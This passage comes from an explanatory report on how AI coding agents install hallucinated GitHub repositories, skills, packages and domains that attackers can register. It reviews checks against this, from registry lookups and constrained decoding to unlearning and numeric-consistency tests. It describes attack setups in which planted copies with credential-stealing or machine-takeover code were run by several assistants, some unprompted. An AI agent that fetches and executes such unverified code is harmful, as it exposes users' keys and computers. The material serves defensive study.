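The same weakness affects other things that agents fetch by name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the user wants something real but the model gets its address wrong. They call the attack HalluSquatting. Their first target was GitHub, where a project's address is the owner's name followed by the project's name. Users often remember only the project's name when they ask an assistant to "clone", or download, it, so the assistant has to supply the owner's name.

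The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the command to clone 15 popular projects, and repeated each request 100 times. The models had no web search. They gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for the ten projects created in 2025, and 0.9% of the time for the five created between 2013 and 2018, probably because their training text included the older projects but not most of the newer ones.

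The 92.4% figure overstates what an attacker could exploit by opening an account, because many of the wrong owners were real GitHub users with no connection to the project, and some were placeholders such as "username". In 27% of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, the model named a nonexistent owner that anyone could have registered. The same wrong answer often recurred, and for 26 of the 60 project-model pairs, a single answer made up more than half of the responses.

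Assistants that searched the web first did much better. In one set of tests with the coding assistant Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when it had searched and 0.9% when it had not. Whether it searched depended on the model and on the wording of the request. Spira and colleagues ran six models in Cursor CLI on the recent projects. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% of its runs and gave a wrong owner in 71.5%.

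To test the attack from start to finish, the team chose `librepods`, a popular project for using Apple's earphones with other companies' devices. They registered the wrong owner name that assistants gave most often on GitHub and put a copy of the real project there. The attack version added a program disguised as a setup check, which searched the computer for files containing access keys and sent their contents to the researchers. The keys on the test machine were fake. Each assistant had 20 attempts.

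| Assistant and model | Downloaded the planted project | Ran the planted program |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |

The attack therefore succeeded in 20–65% of attempts, depending on the assistant. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat ran the program only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the planted instructions and ran the program unprompted. The files' contents did not lead any of the assistants to refuse.

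These rates show that the attack works against real products, but they don't measure the risk of an average request. All of them come from one project, and the team already knew that its wrong address was common. Twenty attempts are also too few to rank the assistants reliably. The paper is inconsistent about the procedure: according to the main text, the team briefly placed the attack files in the registered GitHub project, but according to the ethics section, they added the files only to the downloaded copy on a test machine. If the ethics section is right, the download and the attack were separate steps, and GitHub's malware checks had no chance to intervene.

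The second target was skills, packages of instructions and code that extend a personal assistant. Users of the assistant OpenClaw can ask it to install a skill from ClawHub, a public marketplace with more than 56,000 skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in OpenClaw, tried to install 14 skills ten times each, and in 127 of the 140 attempts it chose a name nobody had registered. Across four models, 38 of 40 attempts to install one very popular skill used the same wrong name.

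Spira and colleagues picked the 14 skills because their names contained a word that assistants tend to drop, or because the title on the marketplace differed from the registered name. The 91% rate for these skills therefore does not carry over to the other 56,000. The invented names came from assistants garbling the names of real skills while translating a request into a command.

The team tested a malicious skill on its own machine. Every Claude model that installed the skill also ran its hidden program, which gave an attacker control of the computer. GPT-5.4, the only model that read all of the skill's code first, ran the program in four of ten attempts.

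Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted did not regard the problem as theirs. GitHub said that letting people create projects under available names is expected behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw closed the reports as outside the scope of their security programmes. Google filed a bug for its product team to evaluate. ClawHub agreed that wrong names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. It added that an attacker would also have to get malware past its scanners. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could do so, because the skills the team published on ClawHub were harmless copies.

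### Invented web domains

An attacker can also register a web domain that models invent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for such domains in its June 2026 report *Phantom Squatting*. It put 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands to two small commercial models released in 2025 and collected 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) led nowhere. Unit 42 designed the prompts to make the models invent addresses, so this rate is not comparable with those that Amani and colleagues found in ordinary conversations.

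Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains in the models' output, but its own breakdown doesn't support that number. It classes 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,600, as being on unregistered domains, and the rest as being on real domains with an invented page or subdomain (the part in front of the main name, as in `billing.example.org`). That allows for at most about 87,600 unregistered domains. Most likely, some of the invented subdomains were also on domains that did not exist, as in the report's main example.

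In that example, on 8 March 2026, the two models produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that looked like the one used by a national postal service's online marketplace. Unit 42 added the domain to a watch list. On 31 March, 23 days later, someone registered it and set up a copy of the marketplace to steal customers' payment details and identity documents. Another domain, which imitated a postal delivery service, was used for a malicious Android app 51 days after it was added to the watch list.

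The attacker had built the fake marketplace with an AI coding assistant. The recovered records show the assistant helping to copy the real shop and write the site's code, but they don't show it suggesting a domain. They therefore don't establish Unit 42's conclusion that the attacker and the researchers had arrived at the domain "via the same mechanism", a model's prediction. The attacker could have chosen the domain without a model, because people who run phishing sites have always used plausible variations on a brand's name, and a model asked about the brand would produce the same variations.

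In another such case from the report, someone registered a domain imitating a large bank in the United Arab Emirates on 1 April 2025 and used it to steal passwords. The models produced the same domain 11 months later. Unit 42 treats this as validating its theory, but it is at least as good evidence that criminals find these names without studying models.

By Unit 42's count, the watch list also held around a quarter of a million plausible domain names for famous brands, and phishers would have registered a few of those anyway. To show that the names a model invents predict registrations, the researchers would need to compare them with equally plausible names that no model had written. Unit 42 reports no such comparison, and it doesn't identify a victim in any of its cases whom a model had sent to the site.

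Similarly, the other headline figure, 13,229 malicious addresses, does not show that attackers registered those sites because models had invented them. These addresses, 0.6% of the total, were already known to be dangerous, which is a good reason not to follow a model's links blindly.

### What registration does to an existence check

A check that only tests whether a package name exists can't stop this attack. Once an attacker registers an invented name, the check passes and the install brings in malware. The check flags the name only while it is unregistered, when the install would have failed anyway.

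The invented names that the five models in Churilov's retest shared made up 42% of the invented mentions. If attackers registered all of those names, the recall of a check that had caught every invented mention would fall to 58%, and every mention it missed would lead to a package under an attacker's control. The actual loss would be smaller because some of those names can't be registered.

Link checks fail in the same way. The fake postal marketplace was a working website, so its server could return a 200. A security filter that relies on past abuse reports would have found none for a domain registered that day. The planted copy of `librepods` was also a real GitHub page. In both cases it would have helped to check who owned the address, which an existence check doesn't do.

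## Checking package names before installation

A check that runs just before installation must establish whether a package name exists and whether it belongs to the right package. A single request to the registry shows whether the name exists. The registry doesn't record what the user meant or whom the user should trust, so a program has to judge that from indirect signs such as the package's age. Every such sign also counts against some genuine packages.

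### From an answer to a registry lookup

The program first collects package names from the model's answer, and this step causes many false alarms. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a checker that has a model write Python code, looks for invented packages and asks for a new answer if it finds any. The first version searched the whole answer, including the prose, and reported words such as "github" as packages, along with `np`, the usual abbreviation for the package numpy. It gave up on 55 of 70 prompts (79%) because every attempt seemed to contain an invented name.

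Raj and Sahu then limited the search to code blocks, which lowered the share to 57% on an overlapping set of prompts. A table of install names, added along with a software update, lowered it to 30%. More than half of the first version's failures were therefore probably errors by the tool itself. When a student typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the tool flagged "and" as an invented package.

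A lookup can also accept an ordinary word that a script has mistaken for a package name. In *Slopsquatting*, the developer Tim Schipper (2026) extracted every install command that his coding agents had proposed in August 2026. An early version of his script also picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from nearby prose. The lookup accepted all three because they are registered package names. The package `both` has only one version, 0.0.0, and `binaries` has none.

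Next, the program sets aside standard-library modules such as Python's `os`, `math` and `json`, which PyPI does not list. Djire and colleagues measured the effect of skipping this step. At default settings, 32.3% of the Python names that eight models recommended were missing from PyPI, but only 24.7% were missing from both PyPI and the standard library, so nearly a quarter of the alarms would have been false. The overestimate of invented names reached 9.4 percentage points in Python when the models had revised their own answers, but never exceeded 2.5 points in Ruby.

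The check also needs a list of private package names to prevent false alarms. Schipper's agents proposed 34 different packages in 121 install commands, and only `argos-mcp` was missing from the registries. He had written that package himself and never published it, so his only alarm in a month was false. The list should also state where each package comes from, because a package manager that looks for private names in the public registry is vulnerable to dependency confusion.

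The program should handle each remaining name according to where it appeared in the answer. `pip install` takes a name literally, so the program should look up exactly that name. An import line gives only a module name, so the program first needs a table that maps modules to packages, such as `cv2` to `opencv-python`.

Raj and Sahu use one table of 24 entries for both install commands and import lines, and consult it only after a 404. Their reason is sound for install commands. If an attacker registered `cv2`, a checker that always converted the name would approve `opencv-python` while pip installed the attacker's package. The rule works poorly for import lines, because the checker never looks up a module in the table if an unrelated package on PyPI has the same name.

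Finally, the program queries the registry. It should again record a timeout or refusal as "could not tell". Whether a 404 is a false alarm can depend on where the name appears. npm returns one for `@ember/service`, which Schipper counts as a false alarm because the name is correct in an import line. In an install command, the alarm would be justified because the command would fail.

### Signs that an existing package is the right one

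The table lists the usual signs and what each one gets wrong.

| Sign | What raises suspicion | Genuine packages it also stops |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The registry entry is days or weeks old | Every new project |
| Release history | One release, or none for years | First releases, and small tools that are simply finished |
| Maintainer | No named author or maintainer | Packages whose authors left the field blank |
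| Source repository | No link to public source code | Closed-source packages, and projects that forgot the link |
| Downloads | Very few | New and specialist packages |
| Resemblance | One or two letters away from a popular name | Genuine packages with similar names, such as npm's `preact` beside `react` |
| Approved list | The organisation has not approved the name | Anything nobody has reviewed yet |
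| Waiting period | The release is younger than, say, seven days | New versions, including urgent security fixes |

An attacker can fake several of these signals in an afternoon by filling in an author, linking to a repository and publishing a few releases. Automated downloads by mirrors and scanners raise the download count without any effort by the attacker. The creation date is much harder to fake because the registry records it, although someone who takes over an abandoned package inherits its creation date.

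A package's creation date is most useful when compared with the end of the model's training data. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count a package as valid only if it had a release before that date. A model writing from memory cannot have learned about a package that did not exist yet, so a newer package with the same name either matches by coincidence or was registered as a trap. This reasoning fails if the model read the name in the user's request or in a search result, so the program should also record where the name came from.

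A waiting period helps only if somebody discovers the malware before the period ends. PhantomRaven had been running for months before Koi Security exposed it, so a one-week wait would not have protected anyone who installed one of the older packages. An approved list doesn't depend on somebody discovering the malware first, but somebody has to review every package on it.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten features, eight of them drawn from the package name. The other two, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, accounted for 82% of its decisions by the usual measure of importance. A one-line rule that flags packages with no maintainers and no GitHub link did just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against the classifier's 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

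Those scores rest on very little data, since each of the seven test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names. An unregistered name has no maintainers or GitHub link by definition, so success on such names is weak evidence of how well the rule handles registered ones. PyPI's public interface also shows almost no maintainers, so in practice the rule mostly checks for a GitHub link. Raj and Sahu did not test it against an attacker who adds one.

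*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a program that estimates the probability that a package name is invented or has been registered by an attacker, instead of giving a verdict. For registered packages, the program considers age, number of releases, author and summary. The researchers ran it on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models, and it raised ten flags that a registry lookup would have missed. All ten concerned two packages, each with a probability of about 0.30. The researchers consider that probability a reason to inspect a package but not to block it, and they stress that both packages may be legitimate young projects.

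The researchers call the ten extra flags statistically significant (p = 0.002), but this treats the ten pieces of code as independent. Counting each package once gives p = 0.5. The flags also came from a set of 100 prompts about niche or invented libraries. On everyday programming tasks, the models invented almost no packages once the researchers converted import names.

When attacks are this rare, blocking packages on weak signs mostly stops genuine ones. If one in 1,000 packages that pass the lookup belongs to an attacker, and the signs catch 90% of these but also stop 5% of genuine packages, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. It is therefore better to ask for a review than to refuse an installation because of a single weak sign.

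### Four cases

The model has put `raingauge-tidy`, the made-up package from the rainfall answer, in an install command. The name is neither a standard module nor a private package, and PyPI returns a 404, so the program stops the installation. It should not install the closest existing name instead, because that may be an unrelated package or a typosquat.

Now suppose someone registers the name and supplies an author, a summary and a GitHub link. The lookup returns a 200 and most signs look fine. But the registry entry is nine days old and the model's training data ended months ago. The program holds the installation because the name the model wrote from memory cannot refer to this package.

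People do register package names that models invent. `css-color-stop` was among the names that all five models in Churilov's retest invented and that were still free in April 2026. When Schipper looked it up on 2 September, someone had registered it, while `dns-sd` and `dom-ains` were still available. The new owner may not be an attacker, since researchers sometimes register such names to stop others from doing so.

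A genuine package in its second week looks almost the same, with one release and few downloads. Raj and Sahu expect their checker to flag such packages for months. The origin of the name can clear one. If the user asked for the package, or the agent found it in the project's documentation, its youth is no longer evidence that the model invented it. The program can then check whether an established project page gives the same install command. A link from the package to the project proves little, because anyone can point a new package at a famous repository. Without such confirmation, the program reports "could not tell" and a person has to decide.

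In the fourth case, a user wants to extract tables from PDF files, which `tabula-py` does, but the model writes `pip install tabula`. Schipper looked up this name and three others from Raj and Sahu's paper, and PyPI returned HTTP status 200 for all four.

| Name | What PyPI holds under it | What the user probably wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `tabula` | A formatter for text tables, last released in November 2012 | `tabula-py` |
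| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last released in July 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building applications on language models |
| `faiss` | A single release from April 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `pil` | A long-dormant package at version 1.1.6 | `pillow` |

Most of the signs don't help with `tabula`, which is far older than any language model and so passes any age check or waiting period. The long gap since its last release is suspicious, but rejecting packages for that reason would also block many small tools that still work. The best evidence is the package's description, which has nothing to do with PDFs. A program can compare that description with the task, or check the name against a list of known confusions. An approved list would also work if it contained `tabula-py` and not `tabula`.

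Schipper's table does not show that models often write these four install commands, because Raj and Sahu also collected import lines, where all four names are correct. For example, code imports `tabula-py` with `import tabula` and Pillow with `from PIL import Image`.

Of the 179 package names that Raj and Sahu's checker flagged, about half were registered on PyPI, and they describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of the 90 flags on registered names concern `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are correct import names of well-known packages. If most of these came from import lines, the checker was flagging correct code, because it never consulted its table of install names once PyPI returned a 200 response. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they have not audited the registered names. Their result shows that a lookup cannot settle such cases, but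 it is poor evidence that attackers or imitators hold half of the names that models invent.

### Restricting names while the model writes

A program can also block unlisted package names while the model is still writing. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the tokens that would lead to an unlisted name.

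The program first has to detect when a package name is coming. It follows the answer as the model writes it and separates prose, ordinary code and install commands. Inside a code block, it changes nothing until a line begins with `pip install`, then treats the rest of that line as one or more package names.

The program then follows each name through a deterministic finite automaton, a kind of map built from PyPI's list of 706,618 names. Each position on the map stands for the letters written so far, and arrows lead to the letters that can come next in at least one listed name. A token usually contains several letters, so the program checks whether all of them, in order, follow arrows from the current position. If they don't, it sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. It permits a space or line break only when the letters so far form a complete listed name.

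Suppose the model has written `pip install rain`, and only three names on the list start with "rain": `rainbow`, `raincloud` and `rainfall`. The model gives the next token "gauge" a probability of 70%, "fall" 20% and "bow" 5%, and the remaining 5% goes to tokens that fit no listed name. The program removes "gauge" and those other tokens, then scales the rest up to total 100%. The model now writes `rainfall` with a probability of 80% and `rainbow` with 20%. Both packages exist, but they may have nothing to do with rain gauges.

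One of the researchers' examples shows the same problem. Python code loads Google's data-format library with `google.protobuf`, so a model may try to install `google-protobuf`, although the package is called `protobuf`. The program lets the model write "google-" because many listed names begin that way. The model can then no longer write `protobuf` and has to complete another listed name that begins with "google-". This installs the wrong software, whereas trying to install `google-protobuf` would have failed with a clear error.

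Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, each on 1,000 rounds of automatically generated prompts. The share of invented names, which had ranged from 3.3% to 8.4% across the models, fell to zero. The design guarantees this result as long as the list is correct. The researchers did not measure whether the new names suited the task. Four of the models recommended about as many packages as before, but CodeLlama's total rose from 1,004 to 1,514, and the researchers do not explain why.

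The method adds little delay. Answers took 0.06 to 0.58 seconds longer, an increase of 7% to 28%. (The paper's text gives a maximum of about 0.3 seconds, but its table shows CodeLlama's time rising from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds.) Building the map for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, so the program builds it once, stores it and reloads it in under a tenth of a second. The models' scores on the coding test HumanEval did not change, as expected, because its tasks rarely call for an install command.

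So far the program covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's dependencies or agents that work through a whole project. It also needs the model's token probabilities, so whoever runs the model has to install it.

The program blocks new genuine packages until someone updates its list of PyPI packages, but each update also adds any packages attackers have registered since the last one. After such an update, the program permits `raingauge-tidy` like any other name. It permits `tabula` even before the update. Using a list of approved packages instead of PyPI's full list would remove most of this risk, but it would also steer the model towards approved packages even when none of them fits.

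### Seven defences on eight small models

Djire and colleagues compared seven other ways to reduce invented package names while a model is answering. They tested eight models from five families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. For each language, they had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 programming tasks from descriptions of popular packages, and asked the eight models to reply with only a list of packages. They checked the names against registry lists from 4 March 2026, plus standard-library modules. In a further test, every prompt told the model to install and use a package that did not exist.

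The table shows the share of recommended names that were invented, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | How it works | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Picks tokens at random according to their probabilities | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | Adds relevant registry entries to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-Refine | Has the model revise its own list up to five times | 25.6% | 59.9% |
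| Greedy decoding | Always takes the most probable token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | Takes tokens from a second model when the first is unsure | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one does | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| ALCD | Compares layers as DoLa does, but only for some tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late layers | 38.0% | 84.9% |

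Retrieval did best on average, though the paper is inconsistent about how often it helped. The abstract gives 18 of the 32 combinations, but in the detailed results retrieval lowered the rate in 24 and had the lowest rate of any method in 19. Nearly all the failures were in JavaScript, where retrieval made seven of the eight models worse and raised the rate by 12.7 points on average. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused this. In Ruby and Rust, retrieval cut the rate by more than 20 points.

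To score the usefulness of the recommendations, the researchers compared them with a set containing the package that had inspired each task and up to nine others with similar descriptions. They measured how many of the model's recommendations were in this set and how much of the set the model had found. In another version, the set consisted of the packages that the model's own code used. Greedy decoding had the highest score under all five definitions. Djire and colleagues consider it the best compromise because of these scores and its lower rate of invented packages. The comparison covers only seven of the eight rows in the table and appears to leave out retrieval.

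The evidence for greedy decoding is also weaker than it looks from the average. Most of the improvement came from Gemma 1B and the two Qwen models, while DeepSeek 1.3B got worse in every language. For DeepSeek 6.7B and Llama 8B, the published rates with greedy decoding and with random sampling are identical to the first decimal in all four languages. Random sampling would be unlikely to produce eight such matches, so one of the two columns probably contains an error.

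False names in the prompt raised the hallucination rate by far more than any method could lower it. The average increase was 43 percentage points, close to the 45 that the abstract gives as the maximum. The largest was 74 points, from 14.6% to 88.6%, for Gemma 4B in JavaScript. Retrieval and Self-Refine gave the lowest rates in 29 of the 32 combinations. The methods that only change how the model picks tokens were mostly useless or harmful, which makes sense because a name in the prompt becomes a very probable continuation and none of these methods checks whether the package exists.

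In this test the models were mostly repeating a name they had been given, much as agents did with `react-codeshift` in the copied instruction files. A registry lookup before installation works as well on these names as on ones a model invents, because the result doesn't depend on where the name came from.

### Changing the model itself

Other researchers change the model so that it invents fewer package names, as the first large study did with further training. Two newer methods are designed to do this without making the model worse at programming.

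Liu, Zhao and colleagues identify the five model components that most strongly favour invented names over real ones and add small sets of adjustable numbers to them, 731 kilobytes in total. They train only these numbers on 50 prompts, rewarding real names, penalising invented ones and keeping the model's other behaviour close to the original. In three open models, this reduced the share of invented names by 79.9% on the training prompts. On new prompts, the share fell by 65.4%, from 44% to 15%. All the prompts had often led to invented names before the change.

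The effect was much weaker outside the task the researchers had trained for. The reduction was 34.0% when they asked for install commands instead of a list of packages, and only 12.8% in generated code. Install commands and code are where an invented name does harm, so the headline figure overstates the protection.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers a set of prompts, and a program checks the package names in its answers against PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the probabilities of the rest of the text close to their original values. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the cycle repeats, so that the model learns to avoid mistakes on more than particular wordings.

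In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, a reduction of 88%, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell by 78%, but the coding average dropped from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained on only 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of the same tasks. The 88% reduction is therefore evidence that the effect survives rewording, but not that it carries over to new tasks.

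Attackers can also exploit this method. If someone registers a name the model invented before the researchers download PyPI's list, the program labels the name as real, and training makes the model recommend the attacker's package more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise auditing the list for such registrations first. Counting only packages released before the model's training data ended, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues do, would automatically exclude most of these registrations.

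## Numbers that contradict each other

Unlike the link and package checks, the number check needs only the text. In the rainfall answer, two figures were enough to reveal the contradiction, because 53 drier stations cannot come from a total of 48. But a long report contains hundreds of figures, and most pairs are unrelated, so deciding which figures to compare is harder than doing the arithmetic.

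### Recording and matching the figures

The program first turns each figure into a record. For the rainfall answer, the records look like this:

| Field | "48 weather stations" | "53 of them" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All stations in the survey | Stations in the survey with a drier year |
| Measure | How many there are | How many there are |
| Period | 2024 | 2024, compared with 2023 |
| Unit | Stations | Stations |
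| Rounding | None (exact count) | None (exact count) |

The check then links records that describe the same quantity, or quantities with a known relation, such as a part and its whole. In this example, the words "of them" supply the link. Each field prevents a particular false alarm. For example, the measure field stops the check from comparing revenue with profit, and the period field stops it from comparing last year's profit with this year's.

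The sentence about the stations also contains 2024 and 2023, which are not quantities. A program must ignore years, version numbers and model names, and even a language model can misread them. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a test of error detection in financial documents, GPT-4o flagged the "2025" in a mention of a first-quarter report as an impossible date.

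Writers use the percent sign for both differences in percentage points and relative changes. He et al. report a "10.70% improvement" when a model's score rose from 43.15% to 53.85%. That is the difference in percentage points, while the relative increase is 24.8%. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, report a "31% increase" when accuracy rose from 0.539 to 0.710, which fits the relative increase. The program should try both readings and raise an alarm only if neither fits.

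Sometimes a number is missing its unit. He et al. write that their 973 documents average 3,784.6 words, but their statistics table gives an average length of 4,544.7 with no unit. The two figures contradict each other if both count words, but not if the table counts something else, such as tokens, so the check should return "could not tell".

### Relations that must hold

Once the program has linked some figures, it applies whichever of these rules fits:

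| Relation | Rule |
|---|---|
| One quantity stated twice | The two values are equal |
| Parts and total | Parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out add up to the total |
| Part and whole | The part is no larger than the whole |
| Share of a whole | The share equals the part divided by the whole |
| Change | The change equals the new value minus the old one, or that difference divided by the old value |
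| Ratio | "Five times as many" means that one value divided by the other is five |
| Average | The average lies between the smallest and largest values |
| Order | If A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then C is not larger than A |

The rule for parts and totals causes false alarms when a list is incomplete. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) breaks down 449 documents by the kind of contradiction they contain and lists 63, 306 and 58, which add up to 427. The breakdown may leave out the smaller kinds, so the program can only require that the sum not exceed 449.

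The rule for averages becomes much stricter when the text also gives the size of each group. In ExpertQA, the larger dataset in Rao and colleagues' link survey, the shares of non-resolving links were 9.38% for Claude, 4.20% for Gemini and 8.47% for GPT-5.1. Any overall rate between 4.20% and 9.38% would pass the simple rule. Weighting each rate by the model's number of links gives 8.22%, which matches the overall rate they report.

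Language models break the rule about order. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models about pairs of dates, places or relatives, and none was consistent throughout. They drew each answer about dates as an arrow from the earlier date to the later one, so a loop of arrows meant that the answers contradicted each other.

### What a rounded figure stands for

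A check that insists on exact sums would raise alarms all over a correct report, because writers round. If a writer has rounded a figure v to the unit u, it stands for any exact value in the interval

[v − u/2, v + u/2]

The program treats each rounded number as a range, so a rate of 8.5% stands for anything from 8.45% to 8.55%. It raises an alarm only if no combination of exact values, one from each range, satisfies the relation between the numbers.

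In their survey, Rao and colleagues report that 8.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's links do not resolve, with 3.2% hallucinated and 5.2% stale. The parts add up to 8.4%, but rounding can explain the difference. The unrounded shares could be anywhere from 3.15% to 3.25% and from 5.15% to 5.25%, so their sum could be between 8.30% and 8.50%, which overlaps with the range that rounds to 8.5% (8.45% to 8.55%). Whole numbers of links also fit. If 56 of the model's 1,735 links were hallucinated and 91 were stale, the shares would round to 3.2% and 5.2%, and the total of 147 would round to 8.5%.

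For sums, the rule comes down to one line. The program raises an alarm if

|total − sum of parts| > ½ · (sum of the rounding units of all the figures)

If a and b are positive, the smallest possible value of a/b is the lower end of a's range divided by the upper end of b's, and the largest is the upper end of a's range divided by the lower end of b's. The ratio's range becomes very wide when b is small compared with its rounding unit.

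The exact values behind rounded figures must also satisfy all the stated relations at once. Suppose a report states that a rate fell from 6.1% to 0.1%, that this was a 79-fold reduction, and that one link in 800 is still broken. One in 800 is 0.125%, which rounds to 0.1%, but a 79-fold reduction from 6.1% requires a final rate of about 0.077%. A program that only compared "0.1%" with "one in 800" would miss this contradiction.

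Ignoring every difference of one unit, instead of using intervals, would hide many real errors in exact counts and years. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) examines a collection of contradictions between Wikipedia passages, of which 54.7% concern numbers. In 42% of those numerical contradictions, the two values differ by one, often because of a date. An exact count should therefore get an interval of zero width.

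The opposite problem arises when writers truncate figures instead of rounding them. Gokul and colleagues report that one model's accuracy fell from 0.679 to 0.497, which they call a 26% decrease. Allowing for rounding in both scores, the decrease is between 26.7% and 26.9%, so the rounded figure should be 27%. Their "31% increase" is between 31.5% and 31.9%. They probably dropped the decimals both times. A program can allow for this by extending each interval upwards to v + u, but it will then miss a few real errors.

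Words such as "about" and "nearly" also widen an interval, and "over 20%" gives only a lower limit. A round number such as 3,000 may be an exact count or stand for anything from 2,500 to 3,500. Unless the text makes the precision clear, the wider interval is safer because it causes fewer false alarms.

### The method on a real paper

The link survey by Rao and colleagues is good test material because it states many of its totals more than once. It lists 61,407 ExpertQA links for Claude, 22,878 for Gemini and 83,736 for GPT-5.1. These add up to 168,021, which matches the total in the abstract, so the program flags no error.

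The other dataset, DRBench, fails the same test, because the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269 but the abstract gives 53,090. These are exact counts, so rounding can't explain the gap. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the dataset, in which case both numbers are correct but the abstract applies 53,090 to the wrong group. The mismatch is still worth flagging, because a reader of the abstract would think the ten rates were based on more than twice as much evidence as they were.

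An alarm about GPT-5.1 is harder to judge. Rao and colleagues report that it returned 83,736 links in total, an average of 46.4 per question. Dividing the total by the average gives about 1,805 questions, but ExpertQA has 2,177, which would make the average 38.5. The same division gives about 2,170 questions for Claude and 2,140 for Gemini, close to the full set. GPT-5.1 may have returned no links for some 370 questions, and the average may leave those out. Both figures would then be correct, so a program should report a contradiction only if the text says that all three averages cover every question.

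Rounding can make consistent figures look contradictory. Rao and colleagues report that when Gemini could check its own links, its share of non-resolving links fell from 6.1% to 0.1%, a 79-fold reduction. Dividing 6.1 by 0.1 gives 61, but 0.1% can stand for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and 6.1% for anything from 6.05% to 6.15%. The true ratio could therefore be as low as 6.05/0.15, about 40, or as high as 6.15/0.05, which is 123, and 79 is well within that range.

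The calculation also shows that the ratio of 79 depends on very few broken links. The ratio implies a final rate of about 0.077%, or about three of the roughly 4,000 links Gemini supplied. One more broken link would have lowered the ratio to about 59, and one fewer would have raised it to about 118.

The method also works on secondhand figures. Some accounts of the first large study of invented package names divide the names into blends of real names (38%), near-misspellings (13%) and pure inventions (51%). These add up to 102%. Rounding three shares to whole percentages can change their total by at most 1.5 points, so rounding can't explain the extra 2. Either the groups overlap or someone has misquoted a figure.

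The 51% appears to be a misquotation. In the original study, the shares by edit distance were 13.4%, 37.9% and 48.6%, which add up to 99.9%, so the last should have been rounded to 49%. The two smaller shares add up to 51.3%, so whoever wrote 51% may have attached their sum to the third group. From the retelling alone, the check could show that the three figures were inconsistent, but not which one was wrong or why.

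### Averages that no set of answers could produce

Psychologists were running checks like these on published papers before language models became popular. One such check, GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), relies on people often answering survey questions with whole numbers. Nick Brown and James Heathers described it in *The GRIM Test* (2017).

Suppose 25 people rate something in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A sum of 86 gives exactly 3.44 and a sum of 87 gives exactly 3.48, so no set of answers gives 3.47, even after rounding to two decimal places.

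The test catches fewer errors as the number of answers grows. With 25 answers, only about a quarter of all two-decimal averages are possible, so the test catches about 75% of averages that are wrong by a random amount. With 80 answers it catches about 20%, and with 100 or more it catches none, because every two-decimal average is then possible.

GRIM can also raise a false alarm when the number of answers differs from the number of people. If eight of the 25 people skipped the question, the average could be 59/17, which rounds to 3.47. If each person's score is the average of four questions, there are 100 answers and 3.47 is also possible. A program therefore needs to check how the researchers calculated an average before flagging it as impossible.

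Brown and Heathers examined 260 articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. In 36 of these, at least one average appeared to be impossible, and 16 had several. They requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the check's precision, because researchers may have had different reasons for not sharing the other 12 data sets, and some of the averages in those articles may have had an innocent explanation.

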